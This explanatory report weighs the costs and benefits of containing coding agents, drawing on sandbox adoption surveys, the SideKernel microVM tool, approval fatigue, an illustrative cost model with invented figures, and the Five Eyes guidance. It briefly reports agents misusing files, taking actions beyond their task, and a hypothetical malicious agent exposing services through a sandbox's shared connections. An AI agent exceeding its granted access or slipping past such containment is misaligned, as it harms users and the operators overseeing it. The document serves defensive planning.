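Sandboxes take little computing time, but most of the coding-agent users in one survey did not isolate their agents. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Among these users, 26 (38.2 per cent) currently ran their agents in an isolated environment, seven had stopped doing so and 35 had never done so.

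The 35 could give more than one reason:

| Reason for never using a sandbox | People |
|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 |
| Did not know of a good option | 11 |
| Benefit did not seem worth the effort | 9 |
| The agent's built-in sandbox was enough | 7 |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

The 33 current and former sandbox users complained mainly about inconvenience. Eight had trouble with network connections, eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. Of the seven people who had given up using sandboxes, six said the security benefit was not worth the effort.

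Prasakis recruited respondents through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and student channels at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. He therefore expects real adoption to be well below 38.2 per cent. However, the survey may also have missed some sandbox users, because Prasakis counted the seven people who relied on their agent's built-in sandbox as never having used one, and some of them may have had it switched on. The sample is small and informal, so the reasons respondents gave are more useful than the percentages.

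SideKernel, which Prasakis built in response, runs Claude Code on a Mac inside a Linux microVM. It automatically gives the agent access to the folder where the user starts it. To share another file, the user can drag it into the conversation and approve the transfer. If the agent starts a test version of a website, the user can open it in the Mac's browser without further setup. SideKernel also copies the user's existing Claude add-ons into the sandbox and can save installed tools for later sessions. A program outside the virtual machine adds the Claude login to each request, so the agent does not hold the login.

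Some of this convenience reduces protection. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the shared folder, and a malicious agent could use the automatic connections to expose a harmful service to the Mac. SideKernel can block all internet access except to Claude's model, but it cannot yet allow a chosen list of other sites. The virtual machine runs Linux, so it is unsuitable for testing native Mac applications.

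Prasakis compared his own product, SideKernel, with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 features related to the users' complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19 of the features, and the other three had 12 each. Prasakis designed and ran the comparison himself, and it records whether each feature exists but not how much time it saves. The paper reports no speed measurements, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review. No one has yet tested whether removing the inconveniences leads more people to use a sandbox.

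### Approval fatigue

An approval prompt interrupts the user and often the agent, which may have to wait for the answer. Users who face many prompts tend to approve them without reading, or to switch them off, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that a weakness in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users choose this setting because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

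Prompts are also hard to judge. In 31 of the reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. To check, the user would have to open and read the file, which takes much longer than clicking a button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products give the least information where users need it most. They often show a preview when an agent edits a file, but only the raw command when it wants to run something.

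Letting people set the rules themselves does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group wrote rules in advance and could choose to have the agent ask before certain kinds of action. That group blocked fewer actions that went beyond the task than people using either of the other two designs, although only one of the differences was statistically reliable. Users had asked to decide each case and then mostly said yes, personally approving 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead.

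*Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than from trust in the agent. It suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that harnesses should save stronger warnings for actions that cannot.

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts, because the harness no longer has to ask about commands that cannot reach anything valuable. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's own figure that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent. A sandbox may therefore save users more time than it takes up, though its protection depends on a correct policy.

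### An illustrative fleet of 1,000 users

The following example uses invented numbers to compare the time lost to containers, prompts and false isolations. Suppose a company has 1,000 users who together run 20,000 agent sessions a day. In each session, the harness starts five tools in containers, one after another, and each takes 0.43 seconds longer to start, the worst delay in the AgentBound tests. The user also answers ten prompts, which take ten seconds each. The security software wrongly isolates the agent in 0.5 per cent of sessions, and each false isolation takes up 30 minutes of the user's time and 15 minutes of an analyst's.

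| Cost | Calculation | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Slower start-up | 20,000 × 5 × 0.43 seconds | 12 |
| Users' time lost to false isolation | 100 × 30 minutes | 50 |
| Analysts' time on false isolation | 100 × 15 minutes | 25 |
| Approval prompts | 20,000 × 10 × 10 seconds | 556 |

The lost time totals about 643 hours a day, or 39 minutes per user. If agents saved each user an hour a day, this would cancel nearly two-thirds of the gain. Most of the lost time comes from the prompts, even though each one seems trivial and a false isolation is far more annoying.

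The balance changes with the rates:

| Change to the example | Users' hours lost to false isolation | Hours spent on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 556 |
| False isolation falls to 0.1% of sessions | 10 | 556 |
| False isolation rises to 2% of sessions | 200 | 556 |
| A sandbox removes 84% of prompts | 50 | 89 |
| Each prompt takes 30 seconds | 50 | 1,667 |

False isolation would take up as much of users' time as the original ten prompts if it affected about 5.6 per cent of sessions, which could easily happen. At the error rate Anthropic reports for auto mode, isolating the agent after every false block would end about a third of sessions with 100 calls, and users would lose about 3,300 hours a day. The 0.5 per cent rate is realistic only if the software isolates an agent on stronger evidence than a single refused call.

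To judge whether any of this is worthwhile, the company also needs to estimate what incidents would cost. Suppose that without isolation or prompts it would have ten serious incidents in a year of 250 working days, with an average loss of $200,000. The expected loss is then $8,000 per working day. Suppose also that an hour of anyone's time costs $60.

Automatic isolation that prevented half of the loss would save $4,000 a day but cost $4,500. The users' 50 lost hours would cost $3,000, which is less than the saving, but the analysts' 25 hours would add $1,500. The company could make isolation save money overall by reducing false isolations or by getting users back to work in 15 minutes instead of 30.

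The ten prompts would cost about $33,000 a day, four times the expected loss. If prompts prevented only 13.6 per cent of the loss, the same as the testers' refusal rate in Anthropic's user study, they would save about $1,100 a day, which would justify roughly one prompt in every three sessions. Users would probably refuse more often if prompts were rare and appeared only before irreversible actions, so the company would do better to keep a few prompts for those actions than to remove them all.

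These conclusions depend heavily on the assumed loss. If an average incident cost $2 million, the expected loss would be $80,000 a day, and even ten prompts a session would be worth their cost if they prevented 42 per cent of that loss. The number of incidents is just as uncertain. A company can measure its prompts and false isolations within a few weeks, but may need years to learn how often serious incidents happen.

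### Containment before efficiency, or a faster rollout

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, accept lower efficiency in exchange for safety. CISA (2026) announced their joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, on 1 May 2026. The version published by Australia's agency, ASD's ACSC, advises that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

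The guidance would limit agents to low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. Many companies would lose more from that limit than from all the prompts and false isolations together, because it rules out some of the work they bought the agents to do. A coding assistant that isn't allowed to work on important code saves its user little time. However, the agencies ask for fewer approval prompts than many products impose. They want human approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as before deleting critical records, and they want the people who design or operate the system to decide which actions need it.

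The agencies support their advice with an analysis of how agents can fail and with invented scenarios, such as a procurement agent whose excessive permissions let an attacker approve payments. They give no measurements of how often such failures happen or how much work the recommended limits would prevent. They argue for caution because these failures are still hard to predict and some cannot be undone. The PocketOS incident shows that the concern is real, but one incident is not enough to determine how much efficiency a company should give up.

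Security vendors argue that containment lets companies use more agents. In CrowdStrike's announcement of its AI Kill Switch, chief executive George Kurtz calls security both "the accelerant and the safety net" for adopting technology. Rick Orloff, the security chief of CrowdStrike customer Everpure, says in the same announcement that the product lets his company "say yes to more agents and more AI, faster".

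This account comes from a seller and one customer, and it includes no figures for how many agents Everpure added or what happened afterwards. A company that expanded its use of agents because of the promised endpoint stop would also have taken on the risk before it had the protection.

Some indirect evidence supports the vendors' reasoning. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than other users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have relied on being able to step in instead of approving each action. The data don't show that being able to interrupt the agent caused them to trust it with more, and an experienced user watching one agent is better placed to step in than a security team watching thousands.

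Weak controls may also lead companies to abandon agent projects. Exame reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. A reliable way to stop agents addresses only the inadequate controls, and it adds to costs through false isolations and staff time.

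Strict limits carry their own risk because employees may work around them. Exame cites a PagerDuty survey of 1,250 professionals at large companies, in which 66 per cent said they had used AI tools against company policy. Exame does not say why. But an employee who finds the approved agent too restricted can often install another or use a personal account, and the company's sandbox, monitoring and kill switch may then not apply.

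The agencies' guidance recommends giving agents more access and independence in stages, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand their work or cut it back. A company with agents on its laptops could start that evaluation with figures it can collect now: prompts per session, the share of isolations that were false alarms, the hours lost to each, and the tasks users abandoned because a permission was missing.
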